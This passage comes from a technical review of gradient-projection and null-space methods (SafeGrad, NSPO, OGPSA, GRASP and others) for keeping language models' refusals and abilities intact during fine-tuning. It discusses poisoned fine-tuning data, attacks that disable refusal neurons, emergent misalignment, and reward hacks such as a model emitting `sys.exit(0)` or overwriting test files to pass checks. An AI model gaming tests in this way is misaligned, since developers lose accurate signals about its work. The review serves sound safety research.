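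Another theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step leaves the loss no higher than one plain gradient step would. The gradients must conflict strongly and differ in length. If the cosine between them is −0.5, one must be at least 3.7 times as long as the other. The loss must also curve sharply along the plain step, and the step must be long. Yu and colleagues call the combination of conflict, unequal lengths and high curvature the "tragic triad".

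The theorem's condition on step length requires a step at least twice as long as the longest one the convergence theorem allows, so the two theorems never cover the same step. An inequality in the proof shows that a plain step of that length does not lower the loss. The theorem therefore compares PCGrad with plain descent only where plain descent has overshot. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so PCGrad may also help when they do not hold, though the theorem does not show this.

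PCGrad's strongest results came from simulated robots. It learned all 10 tasks in one benchmark and about 70% of the 50 tasks in a larger one, while a single network trained the ordinary way learned less than half of each set. Training a separate network for each task eventually matched PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller benchmark and 15 million more on the larger one. Yu and colleagues also tested PCGrad's changes to the gradient's direction and length separately. Each did worse than the full method, and changing only the length did much worse, so in this setting PCGrad was doing more than raising the learning rate.

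### Can a tuned weighted sum do as well?

If PCGrad amounts to a weighted sum whose weights change, fixed weights might work as well with less computation. Two groups tested this in 2022, and both concluded that they do.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared PCGrad and several similar methods with adding up the losses. They ran every method with the same code, chose models on validation data and reported results on separate test data. Several earlier papers had reported validation results, which can make a method look better than it is. They gave plain summing standard protections against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. In ten runs of a two-task test with handwritten digits, the methods' confidence intervals overlapped. Across their image and reinforcement learning benchmarks, no specialised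 method consistently beat the plain sum. Summing also takes less compute, because it needs one gradient computation per step instead of one per task.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the task weights instead. They trained translation models with 120 million parameters from English into two languages at once, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. The results across these shares form a trade-off curve between the two languages. With French and Chinese, PCGrad and the other methods all fell on that curve, so a suitable fixed share would have matched them. In most runs, the methods' implied task weights barely changed during training.

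The specialised methods did worse on French and Romanian, which had 41 million and 610,000 training examples respectively. A fixed weighting of about 30 to 70 did best on both languages, while these methods settled near equal weights and did clearly worse on test data.

Xin and colleagues also suggest that the gains in earlier papers may have come from comparing new methods with others whose learning rates were poorly chosen. The final score varied six to seven times as much across three widely spaced learning rates as it did across random seeds. Computing a separate gradient for each task also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using that computation for a deeper model instead improved performance on both languages.

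Kurin and colleagues argue that the specialised methods work because they act as regularisers, which reduce overfitting. Xin and colleagues think the methods pick different points on the same trade-off curve, and take the Romanian result as evidence that the methods regularise poorly. Kurin and colleagues reply that the benefit of tuning the weights supports a link with regularisation.

For convex losses, minimising a weighted sum with the right fixed weights can reach any point on the best possible trade-off curve between the losses. Other methods can therefore do no better than match a well-chosen weighted sum that has finished training. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so only experiments can show whether another method does better.

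By this critique, projection for safety has to beat the baseline of adding an alignment loss to the task loss with a tuned weight. But tuning the weight requires a way to score the result. A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data may not know how much of the data is harmful, and a weight that suits one customer may fail for another. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that a method would be useful if it reliably found good trade-offs with little tuning. A projection rule that adapts to the data could be worth using for that reason, even if it never beats the best fixed weight.

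### Protecting refusals while a model trains on poisoned data

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, study this customer problem directly. A user uploads fine-tuning data in which some examples pair a harmful request with a compliant answer, and the provider holds a small set of trusted alignment data. SafeGrad computes a gradient from each. If they conflict, it removes the opposing part from the user's gradient and leaves the alignment gradient whole:

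$$g_{\text{final}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{\langle g_{\text{user}}, g_{\text{align}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{align}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{align}} + \rho\, g_{\text{align}}$$

The weight of the alignment gradient, $\rho$, is 1 by default. Unlike PCGrad, this rule always gives the alignment loss priority over the user's loss. To first order, an update can raise the user's loss but not the alignment loss.

The alignment loss is a KL penalty that compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token with those of a frozen copy of the original, using the alignment prompts. Yi and colleagues argue that matching these probabilities gives more information about what the original model treats as safe than ordinary training on refusals, which rewards only the particular words in the example answers.

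In the main tests, the user's data contained 1,000 examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. The rest taught the model to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Yi and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, with 100 alignment examples. They then gave the model 1,000 harmful requests and used a separate safety classifier to count unsafe answers. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers and the accuracy on film reviews averaged over five levels of poisoning. SafeInstr mixes the alignment examples into the user's data, and PTST trains without a safety instruction in the prompt and restores it afterwards.

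| Method | Unsafe, 5% poisoned | Unsafe, 25% poisoned | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9 | 53.8 | 94.3 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 37.5 | 94.2 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 19.7 | 93.4 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 | 93.7 |

SafeGrad's advantage is that its results change little as the poisoning increases. Averaged over the same five poisoning levels, it gave 2.9% unsafe answers on Llama-3-8B and 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, two other open models. When the user's task was school mathematics, Gemma trained with SafeGrad gave 3.8% unsafe answers, and its accuracy on the task was 66.2%, compared with 60.0% after plain fine-tuning.

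The gradients conflicted only slightly. Their cosine similarity was 0.02 when the data was clean, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. At −0.05, projection removes only 0.25% of the user gradient's squared length, which fits with the small loss of accuracy. Removing so little can still matter if the harmful part points the same way at every step and adds up while much of the rest cancels out.

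It is less clear how much of the protection comes from projection. Rearranging the formula shows that SafeGrad, like PCGrad, takes a weighted sum of the gradients, in which the alignment gradient's weight is $\rho$ plus an amount that grows with the conflict. The obvious control is the same KL loss with a fixed, tuned weight and no projection. In their ablations, Yi and colleagues vary the alignment loss, the number of alignment examples and $\rho$, but always keep projection on.

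The closest comparison uses ordinary refusal training as the alignment loss. At 20% poisoning, SafeInstr left 32.7% of answers unsafe, SafeGrad with refusal training left 11.7%, and SafeGrad with the KL loss left 4.4%. The drop from 32.7% to 11.7% seems to come from projection, but part of it might come from the greater weight SafeGrad gives to alignment examples. SafeInstr mixes 100 of them with 1,000 others, so they make up about 9% of the data, whereas SafeGrad adds a full alignment gradient at every step.

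With projection on, $\rho$ made little difference. Raising it from 0.5 to 100 reduced unsafe answers from 4.4% to as little as 3.4% and cut task accuracy from 93.9% to 92.8%. Measured as memory multiplied by time, the full method used almost four times as much compute as plain fine-tuning, and the version with refusal training used about twice as much.

The choice of attack also favoured the defence. The poisoned examples and the alignment data came from the same enriched version of the BeaverTails dataset, and the test requests came from BeaverTails too. The alignment gradient therefore covered the kind of harm the attack taught. The gradient from a reward hack in a programming task might not conflict with one built from refusals, and SafeGrad would then not change it.

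*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses a randomised version of the rule. Its defence trains a model to refuse harmful requests even after an attacker has disabled the neurons most responsible for refusal. When the task and safety gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one at random, projects it against the other and adds the two. Projecting only one avoids shrinking the update too far when the gradients are almost opposed.

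On the same film-review task, with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the randomised rule gave 92% accuracy, and the attack on refusal neurons succeeded 4% of the time. When Gao and colleagues projected both gradients, the figures were 66% and 22%. When they added the gradients without projection, the figures were 59% and 80%. These results are weaker evidence against summing than they appear, because the sum gave both losses equal weight, and Gao and colleagues varied that weight only when using projection. In Yi and colleagues' tests, SafeInstr kept accuracy at about 94% on a similar model without projection. The 59% may therefore reflect a badly weighted safety loss rather than a general failure of weighted sums.

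Choosing at random which gradient to project also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the safety gradient is (−0.5, 1) and the task gradient is (4, 0). If the safety gradient is projected, it becomes (0, 1) and the update is (4, 1). This update's inner product with the original safety gradient is −1, so the safety loss rises. SafeGrad's rule would give (2.7, 2.6), which lowers the safety loss.

### When the alignment gradient is almost zero

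The alignment gradient of a model that already behaves well is tiny, and with SafeGrad's KL loss it starts at exactly zero. A LoRA adapter normally has no effect at initialization, so the model and its frozen copy give identical probabilities. The first step therefore applies the user's gradient without projection.

Protection begins only after the model has drifted. Suppose a model has two weights, the probabilities on the alignment prompts depend only on the first, and the KL loss is half the square of that weight's movement. The user's gradient is (1, 1) at every step and the learning rate is 0.1. The first step moves the weights by (−0.1, −0.1). The alignment gradient is now (−0.1, 0), which conflicts with (1, 1), so the projection reduces the user's gradient to (0, 1). The user's gradient no longer moves the first weight, and the added alignment gradient slowly pulls that weight back.

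The alignment gradient in this example is small, but its direction is accurate, so the projection works. The rule would act the same way if the user's data were harmless, because the KL loss penalises any change to the model's answers on those prompts. It penalises even improvements, since it is lowest when the model matches the original. SafeGrad with this loss therefore loses the main advantage of a one-sided rule, which is that it allows improvement.

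Refusal training has a different weakness. Once the gradients of the example refusals have shrunk, random variation between batches can be larger than the signal the batches share. Suppose this noise is perpendicular to the true alignment gradient and ten times as long. The measured gradient then has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the true one. If the user's gradient directly opposes the true one, projecting against the measured gradient removes only about 1% of the harmful movement. The formula doesn't reveal this problem, because it applies the same projection whether the measured gradient is accurate or mostly noise.

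Yi and colleagues' results with very little alignment data fit this account. With 10 examples, SafeGrad left 31.5% of answers unsafe using refusal training and 4.6% using the KL loss. Refusal training needed at least 100 examples to become comparable. Yi and colleagues attribute the gap to the richer signal in the KL loss. Another possible cause is that the model quickly memorises ten refusals, after which their gradient nearly vanishes even if the model has begun to comply with other harmful requests. Larger alignment batches would reduce the noise but would not restore the vanished gradient.

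## How do null-space methods protect each layer?

Protection based on alignment gradients weakens when a model already behaves well, because those gradients are then close to zero. Null-space methods instead use each layer's inputs, which do not shrink as the model improves. In principle, these methods can keep a network's outputs on stored examples exactly fixed, even when training takes large steps. In language models, researchers have mainly used them to preserve general abilities during safety training, rather than to block unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning.

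### From a layer's inputs to its allowed updates

To protect a layer with weight matrix $W$, a developer runs reference data through the model and collects the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $K$. In a language model, each token of text supplies one column. An update $\Delta$ to $W$ in the null space of these inputs satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, so the layer's outputs for these inputs don't change.

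$K$ can have hundreds of thousands of columns, so it is easier to work with $KK^\top$, a square matrix with one row per input dimension. Divided by the number of columns, this is the uncentred covariance of the inputs. It has the same null space as the stored inputs, because for any direction $v$

$$v^\top K K^\top v = \|v^\top K\|^2$$

and the right-hand side is zero only if $v$ is perpendicular to every stored input. Singular value decomposition splits $KK^\top$ into perpendicular directions and gives each one a value, the total squared length of the stored inputs along it. No stored input uses a direction whose value is zero. If the columns of $\hat U$ are these unused directions, each of length one, the projected update is $\Delta\,\hat U\hat U^\top$.

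Suppose a layer has two inputs, one output and the weights (2, 1). The only stored input is (1, 0), which leaves the second direction unused. The raw update would add (0.5, 0.5) to the weights. The projection reduces this to (0, 0.5), so the weights become (2, 1.5). The output on (1, 0) stays at 2, whereas the raw update would have raised it to 2.5. The output on (0.9, 0.4), a similar input that is not stored, rises from 2.2 to 2.4 because part of that input lies along the unused direction. The raw update would have raised it to 2.85.

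This approach needs much less storage than orthogonal gradient descent. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, one input direction takes 4,096 numbers, while one gradient takes 16.8 million. But the approach is also more restrictive, because each stored input direction fixes everything the layer computes from that input. This blocks 4,096 directions in weight space, one per output, whereas a stored gradient blocks only one.

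### Why the protection can be exact

In *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) prove that if every layer's updates lie in the null space of its stored inputs, the network's outputs on the stored examples never change. The proof works through the network one layer at a time.

The first layer's inputs are the raw data, which training cannot alter. The product of the weight update and these inputs is zero, so the layer's output stays the same. The nonlinear function that follows therefore passes the same values to the second layer. These still match the second layer's stored inputs, so its update doesn't change its output either. The same is true of every later layer. Since every layer's stored inputs are still correct after the step, the argument also applies to the next step.

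This proof doesn't require small steps or a very wide network. Each layer is linear in its own weights when its input is fixed, even though the network is not linear in all its weights at once, and the proof shows that each layer's input stays fixed. The theorem for orthogonal gradient descent, by contrast, needs output gradients that never change.

The proof should extend to a transformer if the store includes the inputs at every token position of each reference text. Attention and the residual stream then combine only unchanged quantities. But training must also freeze or constrain everything else that affects those quantities, such as token embeddings, bias terms and the scaling factors in normalisation layers. Wang and colleagues' image network did not fully meet this condition, because they restrained its normalisation parameters with a penalty instead of a projection.

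One unprotected layer can break the guarantee for the layers after it. Suppose the layer in the example used to receive (1, 0), but an unprotected change earlier in the network now makes it receive (1, 0.1). Its output would rise from 2 to 2.1 with the original weights (2, 1), but it rises to 2.15 with the projected weights (2, 1.5), so the layer's update now affects the stored example despite the projection.

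A LoRA adapter adds $B(Ax)$ to a layer's output, where $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices. If every row of $A$ lies in the null space from the start, $Ax$ is zero on stored inputs and $B$ can change freely. Projecting only the updates to $A$ is not enough if its random starting values already make $Ax$ nonzero on those inputs.

### Two methods from 2021

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, arrived at the same projection by looking at where gradients come from. For a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's weights is

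$$\nabla_W L = \delta x^\top$$

where $\delta$ is the error signal that reaches the layer's output. Each row of this matrix is a multiple of the input $x$, and a batch gradient is a sum of such matrices. Training can therefore move the weights only along directions that its own inputs use. Interference occurs when new inputs share directions with old ones.

Gradient Projection Memory, or GPM, runs a few hundred examples through the network after each task and decomposes the inputs to each layer. It stores the directions with the largest values until they account for a chosen share of the inputs' total squared length, at least 95% in the experiments. If $M$ holds these directions as columns, later tasks use the gradient

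$$\nabla_W L - (\nabla_W L)\,M M^\top$$

Before adding directions for another task, GPM subtracts whatever the memory already covers, so it never stores the same direction twice.

On ten tasks of permuted digits, GPM reached an average accuracy of 93.9%, compared with 82.6% for orthogonal gradient descent and 96.7% for joint training on all tasks at once. It used about 400 times less memory than orthogonal gradient descent and trained almost seven times faster. On ten tasks drawn from CIFAR-100, GPM's average accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 79.6% for joint training, even though its forgetting rounded to zero. Like orthogonal gradient descent, GPM can also run out of free directions. Five dissimilar image tasks used up 78% of them.

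Wang and colleagues' method, Adam-NSCL, keeps a running average of each layer's input covariance, a matrix whose size does not grow with the number of tasks or examples. The method projects the update Adam computes instead of the gradient, so Adam's rescaling cannot undo the protection. On the same ten-task split of CIFAR-100, but with a different network, Adam-NSCL reached 73.8% average accuracy with 1.6 points of forgetting.

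Projecting after Adam has rescaled the gradient preserves the old outputs but weakens the guarantee that the new task's loss will fall. Wang and colleagues prove that the projected step has a non-negative inner product with Adam's step, then treat Adam's step as the gradient. Suppose the gradient is (3, −2), Adam rescales it to (1, −1.2), and only the direction (1, 1) is free. The projected step is (−0.1, −0.1), and subtracting it from the weights slightly raises the new task's loss. Training losses did fall in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so this may rarely matter in practice. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance with Self-Supervision* (2025) extends the method with self-supervised training, in which the network also learns from unlabelled data.

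### Cut-offs and unseen inputs

Exact protection requires directions with a value of exactly zero, which real layers rarely have. There are far more stored tokens than input dimensions, so for any given direction, some token usually has at least a small component along it. The methods therefore treat small values as zero. GPM protects the directions that account for a chosen share of the inputs' squared length and leaves the rest free. Adam-NSCL frees every direction whose value is at most some multiple of the smallest value.

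A cut-off replaces the exact guarantee with a bound. If an update uses only directions of $KK^\top$ with values of at most $c$, then

$$\|\Delta K\|^2 \le c\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

where the double bars denote the length of a matrix when all its entries form one long list. With $c$ = 0.0005, an update of length 1 changes the layer's outputs on all the stored inputs by a total length of at most 0.022. The change reaches the next layer as a slightly altered input, so errors can build up through the network and over many steps.

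Wang and colleagues tested looser cut-offs by raising their multiple from 10 to 50. On a sequence of 25 tasks made from small photographs, forgetting increased from 6.1 points to 11.6. Average accuracy first rose from 58.3% to 59.1%, because the network had more room to learn, and then fell to 57.1%. On the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, forgetting increased from 1.6 points to 3.0, but average accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.0%. The setting with the best average accuracy can therefore cause more forgetting, so it would be a poor choice if the old skill were a safety behaviour.

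With a running average, an old task's share of the covariance also shrinks as data from new tasks accumulates, so a direction that only the old task used may fall below the cut-off. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) instead looks for directions shared by the previous null space and the new candidate. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) builds the restriction into the layer. It freezes a set of low-value input directions and trains only a second matrix that multiplies them, so every change stays within those directions even if the optimiser rescales the gradient.

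A stricter cut-off does not ensure that unseen inputs are protected. In the worked example, about 16% of the squared length of (0.9, 0.4) lies outside the stored direction, and the new weights can act on that part. The method protects unseen text well only if the reference data covers nearly all the directions that text uses. Adding reference data improves this coverage but leaves fewer directions for learning.

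### NSPO: preserving abilities during safety training

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to reinforcement learning. The "alignment tax" is the general ability that a model loses when developers train it to be safer. The paper's algorithm, NSPO, trains a model to refuse harmful requests while preserving its behaviour on mathematics, code and common-sense questions.

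Before training, NSPO runs 1,000 examples from those three areas through the model and computes a projection matrix for each layer. It discards directions with values above 0.0005 and keeps the rest. Training then follows GRPO, with the projection applied to each layer's policy gradient:

$$\nabla_W J_{\text{NSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} q_{i,t}\,\nabla_W\log\pi_W(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})\right]\hat U\hat U^\top$$

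$G$ is the number of answers sampled for prompt $x$, $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $y_i$, and $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens. The factor $q_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ divided by its probability when the model generated the answer.

NSPO drops GRPO's KL penalty. Niu and colleagues argue that the penalty pulls the model back towards a less safe reference model, whereas the projection restricts only changes that would affect general abilities. Dropping it also saves time. A training step on Llama3-8B took 85 seconds with NSPO, 108 with standard GRPO and 81 with GRPO without the KL penalty.

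Niu and colleagues prove two results about the projected gradient. First, its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector, is no larger than the original gradient's. They present this as a guarantee of stable training, but it does not limit the size of the original gradient. Second, a small enough step does not worsen the training objective, as the descent lemma shows for orthogonal gradient descent.

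The objective here is a score from Llama Guard 4, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. The theorem is therefore about a proxy reward, and it would also hold if the model being trained were learning to exploit a flaw in the classifier.

The claim that NSPO preserves abilities assumes $\Delta K = 0$, which holds only approximately because of the cut-off. The formula also projects the gradient rather than the final weight update, so Adam's rescaling could undo part of the protection.

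Niu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, open models that had already had some safety training, on about 11,000 safety prompts. The table compares NSPO with DPO-S, which trains on pairs of safe and unsafe answers; BFPO, which trains on preferences about both safety and helpfulness; and W-DOOR, which combines training on refusals with unlearning of harmful answers. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure the percentage of harmful requests the model complies with. GSM8K tests school mathematics, AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older model, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

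| Model and method | HarmBench (lower is better) | SORRY-Bench (lower is better) | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 7.5 | 34.2 | 75.4 | 96.2 | 13.4 |
| Llama, DPO-S | 5.7 | 14.8 | 62.6 | 93.6 | 10.7 |
| Llama, BFPO | 4.2 | 29.7 | 78.3 | 97.2 | 13.1 |
| Llama, NSPO | 0.2 | 16.8 | 76.4 | 93.2 | 13.4 |
| Qwen, original | 13.8 | 41.9 | 81.7 | 94.4 | 24.1 |
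| Qwen, W-DOOR | 0.5 | 15.0 | 57.9 | 76.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen, BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 83.9 | 95.2 | 24.4 |
| Qwen, NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 82.0 | 94.3 | 24.1 |

NSPO made both models much safer with little loss of capability. Its largest drop in the table was 2.9 points, for Llama on AlpacaEval. Some methods matched or beat it on SORRY-Bench, but they reduced mathematical ability far more.

The main ablation compares NSPO with GRPO, with and without the KL penalty. GRPO without the penalty made the model safe but reduced its general ability. Adding the penalty preserved that ability but made the model less safe. NSPO did well on both. This is good evidence that the projection helps, but a fairer test would have tried several KL weights, since a smaller penalty might also have balanced safety and ability. Niu and colleagues report only one weight for this baseline, given as 0.1 in one place and 0.001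 in another.

It is unclear from further ablations on Qwen how the protection works, because changing the cut-off or the reference data had little effect. Raising the cut-off a hundredfold, from 0.0005 to 0.05, lowered the SORRY-Bench score only from 23.0% to 21.1% and changed the GSM8K score by 0.2 points, though Niu and colleagues say that a looser cut-off makes the model safer and less capable. The model scored 24.5% on LiveCodeBench with a matrix built only from mathematics and 24.4% with one built only from code. Perhaps mathematics and code use many of the same input directions, so that protecting either one largely protects both.

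Niu and colleagues also plotted the models' weights and activations before and after training. NSPO moved the weights further than GRPO did, but on general prompts it shifted the activations no more than GRPO with a KL penalty. The theory predicts this pattern, since weights can move a long way in directions the reference inputs do not use. The plots used t-SNE, which can distort distances, so they offer only rough support.

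### OGPSA: protecting abilities with gradients

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address the same alignment tax using gradients instead of activations. Their method, OGPSA, computes one average loss gradient from 200 examples of helpful answers and another from 200 examples of truthful ones. It makes the two gradients perpendicular to each other and removes the component along each from every safety update. The projected gradient lowers the safety loss faster than any other direction that leaves the two reference losses unchanged to first order.

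This guarantee is weaker than NSPO's ideal case because it covers two average losses, not the model's output on each example, and holds only for small steps. The directions also become outdated as the weights change, so OGPSA recomputes them every 30 steps in ordinary fine-tuning and every 5 steps in preference training. But OGPSA blocks only two directions in the whole weight space, which leaves far more room for learning.

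Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with GPM on Qwen2.5-7B, using 10,000 safety examples that taught the model to refuse. StrongReject measures how well the model resists attempts to talk it out of refusing, and WildChat measures the percentage of toxic requests the model refuses. SimpleQA tests short factual questions, and IFEval tests whether the model follows precise instructions. Higher scores are better on all four.

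| Method | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.8 | 16.0 | 3.3 | 64.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 90.5 | 64.2 | 0.8 | 57.3 |
| GPM | 86.7 | 61.6 | 1.1 | 61.9 |
| OGPSA | 87.4 | 57.6 | 3.6 | 63.0 |

Both projection methods recovered most of the lost ability to follow instructions, but both gave up some safety. Sun and colleagues summarise ten benchmarks in one average, on which OGPSA scores 39.1%, plain fine-tuning 33.9% and GPM 32.6%. These figures match the published scores if the average is the mean percentage change from the original model. On that scale, a rise from 0.8% to 3.6% on SimpleQA adds more to the average than OGPSA's entire lead. Without SimpleQA, plain fine-tuning would come first and OGPSA last. The individual scores are therefore better evidence than the average, and they show that OGPSA keeps more ability but refuses fewer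 toxic requests.

The SimpleQA scores may also reflect willingness to answer more than knowledge. The model learned to refuse from the safety data, and a model that declines factual questions would score badly even if it could have answered them correctly. If so, OGPSA may be protecting a general tendency to answer, which would also explain why the model trained with it refused fewer toxic requests. This would fit with the finding that SimpleQA still recovered to 3.4% when Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 mathematics problems.

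Refreshing the directions was essential. In preference training, the SimpleQA score was 3.4% when OGPSA recomputed them every 5 steps and 1.5% when it never recomputed them, about the same as with no projection. The refreshes added time, and fine-tuning took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain fine-tuning and 4 hours 5 minutes when the training mixed in general data.

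### Why the methods are hard to turn round

NSPO and OGPSA both treat general ability as the old skill and safety as the new one. To block reward hacking, a developer would have to do the opposite and protect good behaviour while the model learns a useful task. Neither Niu and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested this.

NSPO benefits from the difference between its two kinds of training text. A request for help with a crime and a school mathematics problem can produce different activations, so an update can change how the model responds to one and largely preserve how it responds to the other. But a reward hack and an honest solution answer the same prompt, so every layer receives identical input until the two answers diverge.

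Suppose a model has written the first few lines of a program and gives a 1% probability to the hack `sys.exit(0)`, 40% to an honest line that leads to a working solution, and 59% to an honest mistake. If the store includes the inputs at this point, exact protection keeps all three probabilities unchanged, so training can make neither the hack nor the working solution more likely. The reward cannot change this, because it affects the update from a stored input, $\delta x^\top\hat U\hat U^\top$, only through the error signal $\delta$, and the update is zero for any $\delta$.

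Storing different inputs does not solve this. Storing only the text that follows `sys.exit(0)` would not stop the model from writing that line more often. Storing inputs from refusals and honest conversations would protect behaviour on similar prompts, and might keep misbehaviour from spreading to them, but the model could still learn to hack the programming task.

Reversing OGPSA has a different problem, which the same three probabilities illustrate. The gradients here are with respect to the scores that the model converts into these probabilities, in the order hack, working solution, mistake. The gradient that makes the hack more likely is (0.99, −0.40, −0.59), and the one that makes the working solution more likely is (−0.01, 0.60, −0.59). Both take probability from the mistake, so their inner product is positive, at about 0.10, and they do not conflict. A rule that acts only on conflict,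 such as A-GEM's, would leave the hack's gradient unchanged. OGPSA's rule, with the working solution as its reference, would remove that solution's gradient completely and keep about 99% of the squared length of the hack's.

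## Is blocking a behaviour the same task as preserving a skill?

Formally, blocking a behaviour is a special case of preserving a skill. A model that hasn't learned to cheat gives every cheating answer a low probability, and training that kept those probabilities fixed on every prompt would never teach it to cheat. But continual learning assumes that the developer knows the skill and has data for it, and that losing the skill doesn't improve performance on the new task. Reward hacking can violate all of these assumptions. Emergent misalignment violates fewer of them, and the main direct test of projection against unwanted behaviour used problems of this kind.

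### What continual learning takes for granted

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, state the usual aim as finding weights that do well on every task in the sequence, where task $k$ has its own dataset $D_k$ of prompts $x$ and correct answers $y$:

$$\max_w \sum_k \sum_{(x,y)\in D_k} \log \pi_w(y\mid x)$$

In one continual-learning benchmark, a model learns five text-classification tasks in turn, and its final score is its average accuracy on those five tasks, so every old skill has a dataset and a test.

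Developers have plenty of data for some safety behaviours, such as refusing dangerous requests, but often not for reward hacks. Jose and Stastny could list the loopholes in their coding problems because they had put them there, but in an ordinary training environment a loophole is a mistake that nobody has noticed. A developer who had noticed it could often just repair the tests. Projection would be most useful against unknown hacks, but developers have the least information about those. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that developers generally don't know in advance what form the side effects of fine-tuning will take, and emergent misalignment itself came as a surprise.

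Continual learning also treats forgetting as an unintended side effect. When a network learns a new set of shuffled digits, getting the old ones wrong doesn't lower the new loss. Peng and colleagues make a strict version of this assumption, that some set of weights is optimal for every task. If hacking gets a higher proxy reward than honest work, no such weights exist, because a model that never hacks can't reach the highest proxy reward.

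Projection then has to resist a steady push, so small errors matter more. Suppose each training step pushes the weights by one unit along a protected direction, and 1% of the push gets through because the stored direction is slightly out of date. If the pushes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the weights typically drift about one unit over 10,000 steps. If they all point the same way, the weights drift 100 units.

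Emergent misalignment lies between the two tasks. Betley and colleagues' insecure code contains nothing about enslaving humans, so the broad misbehaviour is a side effect, as forgetting is. But it may also make the training data easier to fit. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out that the code came from a prompt asking for subtle, hidden vulnerabilities, so a malicious persona makes every example more likely. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that general misalignment takes smaller weight changes than misalignment confined to one domain.

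The last assumption is that the test will resemble the stored examples. Emergent misalignment is worrying because it appears on prompts unlike the training data, and these prompts may be just as unlike the alignment data. Protection can sometimes extend to such prompts. Wang and colleagues trained a Llama model on general instructions and then on a series of classification tasks. With ordinary adapter training, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that was not one of the tasks, fell from 37.5% to 23.3%, about the score expected from guessing. With their method, O-LoRA, it fell only to 33.6%. This is encouraging, but the classification tasks did not push the model towards wrong answers on the exam.

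### What each design can guarantee

A developer can use projection to block unwanted behaviour in three ways: by protecting the model's outputs on alignment data, by removing a direction tied to the bad behaviour, or by confining updates to directions they trust. These methods need different information and offer different guarantees.

The classical theory carries over best when the developer protects outputs. A null-space method can keep the outputs on stored examples exactly fixed. To first order, orthogonal gradient descent can do the same, and GEM can keep the average loss on those examples from rising. The developer needs examples of good behaviour but doesn't have to know what the bad behaviour will be. However, none of these guarantees covers prompts outside the stored examples. This problem is easier for NSPO and the method of Sun and colleagues, because they protect general abilities,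 such as mathematics, for which representative data is easy to find.

Removing a bad direction can keep the first-order guarantee of orthogonal gradient descent if the developer knows the hack. The developer writes out the hack, computes the gradient of its log-probability and stores this gradient as the protected direction. In the earlier example, where the model gives 1% to `sys.exit(0)`, 40% to the working solution and 59% to the mistake, this projection removes only about 1% of the squared length of the working solution's gradient. To first order, training can then make the solution more likely while the hack stays at 1%.

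However, this protection covers only one hack. Suppose the model also assigns 1% probability to a different hack, such as overwriting the test file, and 58% to the mistake. Projecting out the first hack's gradient leaves about 90% of the squared length of the second hack's gradient. In a real network the two gradients might overlap more, and a method based on one general direction of misbehaviour depends on that overlap.

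GRASP, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method, looks for such a direction without labels. It first fine-tunes the model with no protection. For each layer's weight matrix $W$, it then finds the pattern $uv^\top$ that accounts for the largest share of the change, where $u$ and $v$ are arrows of length one. Finally, it starts the training again and removes that pattern from every gradient. The quantity it tries to hold fixed is

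$$h(W) = u^\top W v$$

Because $h$ is linear in the weights, plain projected steps on the full matrix would keep $h$ exactly fixed, whatever their size. Adam can reintroduce some of the movement, but Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found that the final change contained on average 49 times less of the pattern with projection than without it.

Behaviour can change even when $h$ stays fixed. Suppose misbehaviour depends on the sum of two weights, and the developer has found only the direction (1, 0). An ordinary step of (0.3, 0.4) raises the sum by 0.7. The projected step, (0, 0.4), still raises it by 0.4, so longer training can reach the same result. The experimental evidence is mixed. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on bad medical advice, GRASP cut misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing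 Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that projecting a misalignment subspace out of the weight gradient had no effect, although projecting it out of the activations prevented broad misalignment.

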